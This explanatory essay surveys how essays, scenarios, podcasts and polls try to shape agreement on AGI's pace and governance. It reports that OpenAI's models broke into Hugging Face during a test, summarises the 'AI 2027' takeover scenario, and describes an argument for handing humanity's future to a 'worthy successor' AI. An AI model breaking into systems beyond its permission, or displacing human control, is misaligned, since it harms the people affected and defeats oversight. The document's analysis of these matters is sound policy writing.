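# Public conversation and elite engagement as a way to build agreement on where AGI should go

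## What the strategy is and what people are asked to agree on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them across most of it. Several companies are openly trying to build both. Whether and how they should is a political question that a loose collection of researchers, campaigners, writers and executives is trying to settle, largely by persuasion. They write essays and scenarios, record long interviews, hold events, collect signatures and brief legislators. They expect policy to change if the public and people in power change their beliefs about AGI.

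The strategy aims to build agreement on the AGI trajectory, which means how fast AI develops, who controls it, what limits apply and what purpose it serves. Many participants fear existential risk, which covers human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Others worry more that a few companies will end up with too much power, or that a rival country will develop AGI first. So they ask their audiences for different and sometimes opposite things.

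### What the words mean

The short definition of AGI leaves out a good deal of disagreement about what the term means. According to the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, the term dates from 1997, when it was used to distinguish AGI from "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in a narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s, and people have since stretched it to suit their purposes. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could create $100 billion in profits.

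Pollsters need a tighter definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel using a strict test, under which a commercial system must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a looser definition, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of them, 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The median expert on the Institute's panel expected it in 2050. Some of that gap is a real difference of opinion, but a fair part of it must come from the definitions.

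"Superintelligence" no longer has a settled meaning either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that defines it, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. The definition covers an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and also one capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. A system could meet the second criterion while remaining poor at most human work. A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, noted that the leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial". If the new usage catches on, a call to ban superintelligence will sound to many Americans like a call to ban AI.

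### From a message to a law

The strategy is a chain of steps. A message reaches an audience, and some of the audience change their beliefs, or keep their beliefs but give the issue more weight (political scientists call this weight salience). Officials then take public positions, the issue reaches the formal agenda, and policy changes. Elite engagement, meaning direct contact with legislators, officials, executives and leading scientists, starts later in the chain, because a campaigner can brief a senator without first changing public opinion.

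People can easily mistake success at an early step for success at the last one, so it helps to split the outcomes into seven steps, each with an example.

1. Attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* described the alarm that followed as global.
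2. Belief. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, as reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
3. Public position. Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. The United States and China did not sign.
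4. Formal debate. The UN Security Council took up controls on AI on 23 September 2026.
5. Bill. Sanders and Casar proposed their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same day.
6. Law. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, which obliges the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.
7. Enforcement. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and this step begins when the attorney general actually does so against a company.

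A campaign can stall at any step on the ladder. For example, Ortutay and Sanders reported that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump handles the issue. He has still pushed back against slowing AI. The ladder also leaves out what would have happened if nobody had campaigned.

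### When talk should be expected to work

Three older ideas from political science about the links between talk and policy often come up in arguments about AI.

John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists keep in circulation, and politics, meaning elections, turnover and the public mood. A policy window opens when an event gives someone the chance to join the three, and it soon shuts. Talk rarely opens the window, but advocates spend years making a proposal familiar so that it is ready when the window opens. The summer of 2026 looks like such a case. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for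 most of two years. Then OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. If Kingdon is right, those incidents were the main reason the window opened, and the earlier talk affected which proposals were ready. That makes it hard to work out how much credit the campaigners deserve.

Writing in the journal *International Organization* in 1992, Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Governments that face a technical problem they don't understand turn to such a network, and its influence grows when its members take posts in ministries and international bodies. Haas had studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where the governments that had given ecologists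 a foothold became the strongest supporters of pollution controls. He would expect talk to change policy when officials are uncertain and the experts agree with one another. Officials are clearly uncertain about AI, but the experts agree only in part.

The Overton window is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the 1990s he described the range of policies that a politician can support and still win elections. He thought politicians mostly choose from within this range, so anyone who wants a policy outside it should try to change public opinion. On this view, change is slow and legislation comes last. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023, fits this pattern. Its organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to remove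 that obstacle. But the Overton window only describes what a politician could say without losing elections. Judging by the AP-NORC poll, slowing AI down is now well within the window, yet the president has not changed his position.

These pieces of advice compete for a campaigner's limited time. Kingdon would have the campaigner focus on the staff who draft bills, Haas on the scientists, and Overton on the voters.

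### Near, dangerous, and what to do

"Agreement on AGI" can mean agreement on how near it is, how dangerous it is, or what to do about it. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the others. Trump told the UN that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. People who want to ban AI make about equally strong claims for its importance, but Trump concluded that the United States should speed ahead. So a campaign that persuades officials that AGI is near, but not that it is dangerous, may strengthen the case for a race.

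The people who want a ban need their audience to accept strong claims. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that nobody knows how to build it safely and that building it with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the same case in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, presses legislators for a prohibition. The Sanders–Casar bill would write this prohibition into US law and also pause advanced AI development. Casar says it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input.

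Others want to slow down but still reach AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and outside evaluators in a September 2026 essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told his staff that he was open to slowing down, as Insider.gr reported. Both continue to develop AI. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Sanders criticized half measures like these, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than just ease off the pedal.

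Trump took the opposite position at the UN. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him as saying, "We will only encourage super intelligence." He attributed the warnings to the same people who had warned about global warming. His reasons are economic growth and competition with China. His policy is a little less hands-off than his speech. TVW described a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release.

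Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers and policy leaders about AGI, wants them to discuss what would make an AI a "worthy successor" to humanity, one that people could rightly hand the future to. This is a possible direction for AGI, though few politicians would put it in those terms, and it rests on the assumption that AGI will be extremely powerful.

Two other camps doubt the premise. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI, like electricity or the internet, is very important but slow to spread, because organisations have to change around it, and that it can be controlled by fairly ordinary means. They want governments to build resilience against accidents and misuse, and think drastic steps to head off superintelligence would probably backfire. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also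 thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown. TVW quoted him as saying the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get all their information through AI. AI Now goes further and rejects AGI as a way to frame the discussion.

### How far the experts disagree

Surveys of AI researchers are the closest thing to a test of whether an epistemic community exists. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series since 2016. Its latest round appeared in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the main numbers. AI Impacts analysed replies from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues, about a tenth of those it invited. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the answer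 had been 2061. But when AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could take over every *occupation*, the answer was 2098.

That gap of 56 years is a reason for caution about every date in this debate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several more, including a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, although the data behind that pattern are thin. AI Impacts' date of 2042 was 18 years away when the researchers answered. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, which was 24 years away, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three of their dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance.

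The panel may also be slow to update. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the other extreme. In the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, the group says that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, looks likely in 2027 after all.

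The most quoted figure on danger also comes from AI Impacts. Its respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median in 2023 was 5%. Scher cited the survey on TVW as a median 10% chance "that this technology kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. The slip is small, but it shows how a survey answer can lose its qualifications when repeated to an audience.

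Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 round of the survey because many of the questions took the existential-risk point of view for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the survey put the question in four wordings and got similar results from all of them. That largely answers the objection about wording, but researchers who dislike the premise can still decline, as Dietterich did, and the results then leave out their views.

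*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked 4,260 researchers, in an open question, what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation, and another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems to human intentions. The UCL team read this as support for the "normal technology" view. It's weaker support than it looks, because a person can think a catastrophe 10% likely and still worry more about fraud. AI Impacts' respondents showed a similar pattern: 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI spreading false information, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL fieldwork also dates from mid-2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

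Newer polls are smaller and harder to summarize. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the chance between 60% and 80%, some others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, while Yudkowsky refuses to give a percentage.

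Some of the alarming numbers concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer, see the group's answers and then answer again. NDTV, apparently describing the same study, reported a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless safeguards improve. The threshold for catastrophic harm was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening humanity's future.

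Researchers disagree most about what to do. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Cybernews's respondents leaned further towards caution in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% favoured slowing the most powerful models, 15.7% a temporary pause and a quarter the current pace. Cybernews surveyed only 103 people and asked a different question, so its results are at most a hint that opinion has moved towards caution.

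Interviews give the same impression. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

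Haas's theory requires shared beliefs about causes and a shared policy aim. AI researchers have moved closer to agreeing that the risk is worth taking seriously, but they have no common policy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly guesses that a survey of American and Chinese experts, which nobody has yet run, would find many contradictory answers and no clear majority. It predicts that views will converge as the risks become more visible, and that dialogue between experts would speed this up. Much elite engagement is based on the hope that this prediction is right.

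### Does talking about AGI make it seem inevitable?

If AI Now is right, talk about AGI does harm whichever direction the speaker favours. AGI has no agreed definition or test, so a claim that it is two years away is very hard to contest. If the claim is repeated often enough, AGI begins to look inevitable, since if one company doesn't build it another will, and governments get an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use. The prospect of AGI is then used to dismiss other concerns. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the ground that people aren't set up to solve climate change and AGI might. In AI Now's account, money keeps going to the few companies that can afford the largest models, and nurses, parents and workers are no longer treated as experts on their own hospitals, schools and jobs.

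AI Now thinks warnings about extinction make this worse because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and reinforce the idea of an arms race with China. It says the warnings also advertise what they oppose (a "Streisand effect") and reduce the debate to a choice between faster and slower development.

Some of these arguments hold up better than others. AI Now cited an early 2025 AAAI survey as evidence that researchers doubt the promise of AGI. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Cybernews's October 2026 sample, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but 45.6% said current methods are or may be enough. The questions and samples differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but doubt as widespread as AI Now described is harder to find. The arms-race point looks stronger now that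 a president says "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and has adopted "super intelligence" as a term of praise. AI Now offers no measurement of the Streisand effect. The AP-NORC poll also gives little sign that fear of losing control crowds out other concerns, since Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control.

People who want a public debate about AGI have a reply, though they have mostly not addressed it to AI Now. Lazar and Pascal note in *AGI and Democracy*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, that company leaders are working explicitly towards AGI and expect it within two to five years, and that even some prominent sceptics won't rule it out this decade. If the public stays out of the debate until AGI arrives, it may never get a say. On this view, public silence is what makes AGI inevitable, and discussing it openly allows people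 to refuse it. A campaign for a ban assumes that they can. Coxon answered the charge of hype directly when he resigned, writing that the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt".

AI Now wants ordinary people to have more say over AI, starting with the systems already used in hospitals, schools and workplaces. Lazar and Pascal also want this, but they would have people first consider whether a democracy should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all.

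## Essays and scenarios written to reach people in power

Much of the public conversation about AGI starts when one or two people post a long piece online, without a publisher or peer review. A few of these pieces have reached the White House. Three are worth following closely: "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; "AI 2027" (April 2025) by the AI Futures Project; and "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) by Dario Amodei.

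An essay's readership is the weakest evidence of its influence because it shows only that the essay got attention, though admirers tend to point to famous readers. An official can read an essay and never cite it, or cite it and ignore its advice. A citation shows that somebody found the essay useful, perhaps only for a definition. Showing that an official acted on an essay requires a decision that matches its advice and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

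### How an essay travels

The first readers are usually researchers, employees of AI companies, and people who follow a few specialist forums and newsletters. They argue about the essay on social media until someone with a much larger following shares it, as Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, did with "Situational Awareness". Journalists and podcast hosts then interview the author, and officials and their staff learn about the essay from those interviews.

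"AI 2027" reached Vice President JD Vance within about seven weeks of its publication. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published Ross Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), in which the columnist questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. The headline included the phrase "Total A.I. Domination". Six days later Douthat's podcast carried an interview with Vance, who had read the scenario.

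Podcast hosts have considerable influence over which arguments officials hear. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that the White House seemed to take its cues from a few technology podcasts, and that their hosts would not let him rebut "AI 2027". He was guessing about the White House, and his complaint about the hosts, though first-hand, gives only his side.

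The head of a large AI company can reach people in power without going through specialists. In January 2026, Amodei gave Axios a 38-page essay before he published it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened with his warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage, and the same sentence introduced him as "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business". This gives some support to AI Now's complaint that such warnings also serve as advertising.

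### What a dated story does

"AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows an invented company called OpenBrain month by month as it trains a series of AI models that speed up AI research. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, the US government centralises computing power, brings in outside oversight and keeps control. The AI Futures Project says the second ending isn't a recommendation, but an official who reads it can picture what someone in their job might do. A technical forecast, which might give a probability for each year and a long account of the method, is harder for an official to use. The research supporting "AI 2027" is on separate pages.

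Stories can also convey speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A busy legislator will probably remember the comparison, but it includes no dates, so nobody can later check whether Amodei was right, the way they can check "AI 2027".

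Detailed stories persuade people more than they should. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion *and* a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

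"AI 2027" has many steps. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 11% (0.8^10). Part of Marcus's original criticism was that the scenario was conceivable, but events were vastly more likely to go some other way. He also called it fiction rather than science and found the reasoning behind its central prediction thin.

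The first half of Marcus's criticism applies to every detailed scenario, including the ones armies use for planning. The scenario can be useful without its exact sequence of events coming true, as long as AI that automates AI research is plausible soon and governments would handle it badly. The second half of the criticism is more important, because a thin argument for the central prediction would leave the rest of the scenario with little support. For readers in government, it matters whether they came away believing the general claim or the date.

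### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project proposal

Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He expected automated researchers to carry AI well past human level soon afterwards. He warned that AI companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them, and that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and predicted that the government would take charge of building AGI through something like the Manhattan Project.

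Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its annual report. In the technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the commission's top recommendation.

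The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half is roughly the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence, so it isn't clear when the project would be finished. The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

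The essay may have led to this. The timing fits, because the commission was finishing its report in the months when people in Washington were passing the essay around. The word "AGI" and the comparison with the Manhattan Project also fit.

The USCC chapter itself gives less support to the idea that Aschenbrenner's argument persuaded the commissioners. If the argument had persuaded them, one would expect their analysis to include some of it, such as why AGI might be near or why the companies need better security. The chapter instead covers chips, cloud computing, AI models, data and military uses, and AGI does not come up again in those pages. The notes to its introduction and to the start of its AI section cite newspapers, think tanks and testimony, but not the essay. The missing citation is weak evidence, because the recommendation has no notes at all. The commission also says that it consulted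 experts, any of whom could have mentioned the essay.

A citation wouldn't have settled the matter either. The same chapter cites AI Now on how to measure computing power, and the commissioners used its definition but recommended the opposite of what AI Now supports.

Competition with China explains most of the recommendation, even without the influence of any essay. The chapter drew on a hearing on 1 February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published, which is recorded in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave an opening statement at the hearing. When the report came out, he told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's chapter supports a weaker claim. It describes a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the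 world in AI by 2030 and a newer initiative to spread AI through the economy. It also reports that industry insiders put Chinese companies at least a year behind American ones, and that the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, put the gap at two years.

So the essay may well have helped to make "AGI" the name of the goal. The wish to beat China to it already existed, and a commission that thinks about industrial competition would ordinarily turn to long-term contracts and priority ratings. A commissioner's or staff member's account of how the recommendation was written could change this judgement. The recommendation did not quickly become policy. The commission can only advise, and when Axios (2025) interviewed two of its members the following February, they still wanted lawmakers to set up the project.

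### Can a warning start a race?

Some people in the AI safety community, who had spent years saying that AGI was near and dangerous, blamed themselves for the commission's recommendation. Critics told them it had been predictable that some officials would believe the claims about power and discount those about danger.

The usual reply is that officials can see for themselves that AI is improving, so they would have thought of a race even if no one had written to them, and would have had fewer people around them who understood the risks. That is plausible for 2026, when a president talks about "super intelligence" at the UN. It's less convincing for 2024, when few people in Washington used the term AGI and a well-timed essay could have led officials to the idea a year or two sooner.

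Aschenbrenner is an awkward example for either side, since he wanted the United States to win and readers understood that. But he also asked for tightly secured laboratories and a serious effort to control the systems, and neither of the commission's two actions addresses these. If the commissioners did take their idea from him, they took the part that suited a panel focused on threats from China. Writers who want AI to slow down can expect officials to be just as selective with their work, and their case is harder because officials are likely to drop their main point.

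### Vance reads "AI 2027"

The scenario was meant to warn people, and one of its readers was the US vice president. In Douthat's interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, published on 21 May 2025, Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest. Douthat asked whether the US government could bring about a pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and the United States could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

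Vance's interview on *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* lasted more than an hour and was mostly about immigration, trade and religion. The part on what worried him about AI took about four and a half minutes, going by the chapter marks.

People who follow AI policy disagree about how encouraging Vance's answer was. On the hopeful reading, a vice president treated a pause as a real possibility and named the main practical obstacle to it, which is that neither country can trust the other to stop. He could easily have dismissed the idea, since American officials had been talking about beating China in new technologies for a decade. On the sceptical reading, Vance was still worried about losing the race even after a story in which racing kills everyone. An official who sees only a choice between pausing alone and keeping up with China will always reject the pause.

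Both readings fit what he said. Neither implies that the essay caused any policy, and no public decision by Vance or the administration traces back to it. The AI plan that the White House published two months later was titled *Winning the Race*.

Marcus, by contrast, writes that many of the talking points in "AI 2027" had "resonated in Washington's talking points" and that the country had built its whole AI policy on the mistaken idea that AGI was imminent. But "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, and Axios was already describing a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, and an administration with little interest in regulating AI, that February. The essay might have reinforced a belief that AGI was close, but it can't have created a policy that was in place before it was published.

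A reader of the authors' blog compared them with the people who make cars safer. A regulator can force a recall, and safety staff inside a carmaker can change a design, but a blog can do neither. He said he would be persuaded if a politician or an AI company announced that it was working with the authors or considering their recommendations, or if the authors reported whom they had met and what came of it. That is a fair test. Other commenters answered that the authors had talked to members of Congress and that public persuasion had changed policy before, which may both be true but would not meet his test.

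### What happened when the date moved

Later in 2025 Kokotajlo said publicly that he now expected AGI to arrive later than it does in the scenario. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, was angry and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus was clearly pleased to report this, and he is the only source cited for Krishnan's reaction. He added that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade.

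The authors had a reasonable defence. They had chosen 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year, and Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, was already 2028 when they published. Good forecasters also revise their dates in light of evidence. But because the title "AI 2027" contains a year, busy officials were always likely to remember that year and forget the uncertainty around it.

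In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published grades for all its own predictions up to the end of 2025. On the measures it could quantify, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029.

The worst mark was for "coding uplift", meaning how much faster programmers work with AI. The authors explained that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because they wrote the scenario before METR published its study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of the year, uplift had reached about the level they had assumed for early 2025. They said this made the grade "arguably" too harsh, and conceded that nobody measures uplift well. One reader pointed out that users of a single Anthropic model had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

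The scenario was wrong in other ways that matter for policy. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead, and the authors now put the lead at no more than two months. It also had OpenBrain making large advances in secret, but a reader noticed that companies were releasing their best models soon after finishing them. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. An official who had planned around one secretive front-runner would have planned for the wrong situation. A lawyer at a metalworks in Peru raised a different objection, which repeats the "normal technology" argument. He said AI could prepare his filings faster but couldn't shorten the months he waited for an environmental permit.

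People tend to be lenient when they grade their own predictions, but the authors' claims were specific enough for outsiders to dispute in detail, and some did. Most essays about AGI are not specific enough for this. The next grades could be worse. One of the group's forecasting models implied that, if AI kept to the scenario's pace, by the end of 2026 it would complete tasks that take a person three working weeks, with 80% reliability. A newer forecasting model put the task length at about a year. METR's result in May 2026 was just over three hours. Stronger AI models have appeared since and are hard to measure with METR's tests, but that is a very large gap to close in seven months.

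Even so, the group's most recent update has moved back towards its original date. An official who has heard 2027, then later, then 2027 again might understandably ignore the next announcement. A harder problem is that the group guessed it would be difficult, even at the end of 2026, to say with confidence whether a takeoff, their word for the start of an intelligence explosion, would begin in 2027. If they're right, officials who wait for the forecast to be confirmed will have almost no time left to act. Anyone who asks them to act earlier has to rely on a date that may change again, and the first revision has already made officials less patient.

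### Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei didn't need to persuade anyone in order to act on his own essay, at least on part of it. He published it on 12 September 2026, when he already ran one of the companies that he wanted to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and he made three proposals, which the news agency ANI summarised in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026):

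- outside evaluators should work inside the AI companies;
- the companies should coordinate on how fast they advance;
- governments should cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a third AI developer, posted "Dario is right" without making a commitment.

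Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had held back one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Within two days, Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, writing that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Bernie Sanders objected for the opposite reason, that slowing down isn't enough.

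Of the three essays, this one has the strongest evidence of changing someone's actions, because Altman responded to it directly with a pledge that adopted one of its proposals. But he had his own reasons to offer reassurance after the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter in July, so the essay may only partly explain the pledge. The pledge is also a public position, and does not itself put evaluators in place with access to the models.

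The two companies took up the first proposal, which demanded the least of them. It lets an evaluator report that a model is dangerous but does not oblige anyone to stop training it. Coordinating on pace is much harder. It would need Zuckerberg's cooperation, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking competition law unless a government permits it. Global cooperation needs Trump's support. His government did agree to talk to China about AI later that month and signed a voluntary accord with six companies, but he has kept promising never to stifle the technology.

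## Long interviews with researchers and policy leaders

In a long interview, the guest has to respond on the spot to objections the host chooses, whereas an essayist can choose which objections to answer. Interviews also bring in people who would not write a scenario about AGI but are willing to talk about it for an hour, such as UN officials and policy staff at AI companies.

Daniel Faggella launched his podcast, The Trajectory, in March 2024 to change what researchers and policy leaders talk about. He is head of research at Emerj, a company that studies how businesses use AI. *Introducing 'The Trajectory'* sets out three questions for the show: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future people are moving towards or should be, and what to do about it. A posthuman future here is one that present-day humans no longer lead.

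Faggella had two complaints about the existing debate. One was that it stayed on near-term policy, such as whether to speed up or slow down AI and how to make it safe. He called these minor disagreements compared with the question of what AI is for. The other was that people moralised, with founders calling any regulation anti-capitalist and policymakers accusing founders of caring only about profit. He promised to ask his guests what they were ultimately aiming at, and to discuss their incentives without blaming them for having them.

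Faggella's complaint about moralising is easy to accept, but his complaint about near-term policy is harder to accept, because a decision about pace this year could determine who gets to choose AGI's purpose later. Two other podcasters, Aza Raskin and Randy Fernando, made the opposite complaint in Center for Humane Technology's *AGI Beyond the Buzz* (2025), arguing that debates about definitions and timelines distract people from governance, accountability and preparing society. Faggella himself still covers near-term policy in a separate series on AGI governance, which is about what regulators should do now.

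### The "worthy successor"

The show's other main series is about Faggella's own idea. According to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes how he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asks why humans should stand in AI's way if it could carry the flame much further and have kinds of experience that humans can't imagine.

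The main objection is that anyone who calls something "more valuable" must say to whom. Vox's writer argued that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a room of Faggella's supporters that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

A defender of the idea can partly answer this by saying that if an AI were conscious, it would be a "someone" too, and its experiences would matter to it. That would be a reason to treat the AI well, but it wouldn't give anyone the authority to hand over the future on behalf of eight billion people who haven't agreed to it. There is also no accepted test for whether an AI is conscious. Choosing a successor because it has the most of one property, such as consciousness or intelligence, carries another risk. People value many things about human life that they can't define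 well enough to specify, and the successor could lack all of them.

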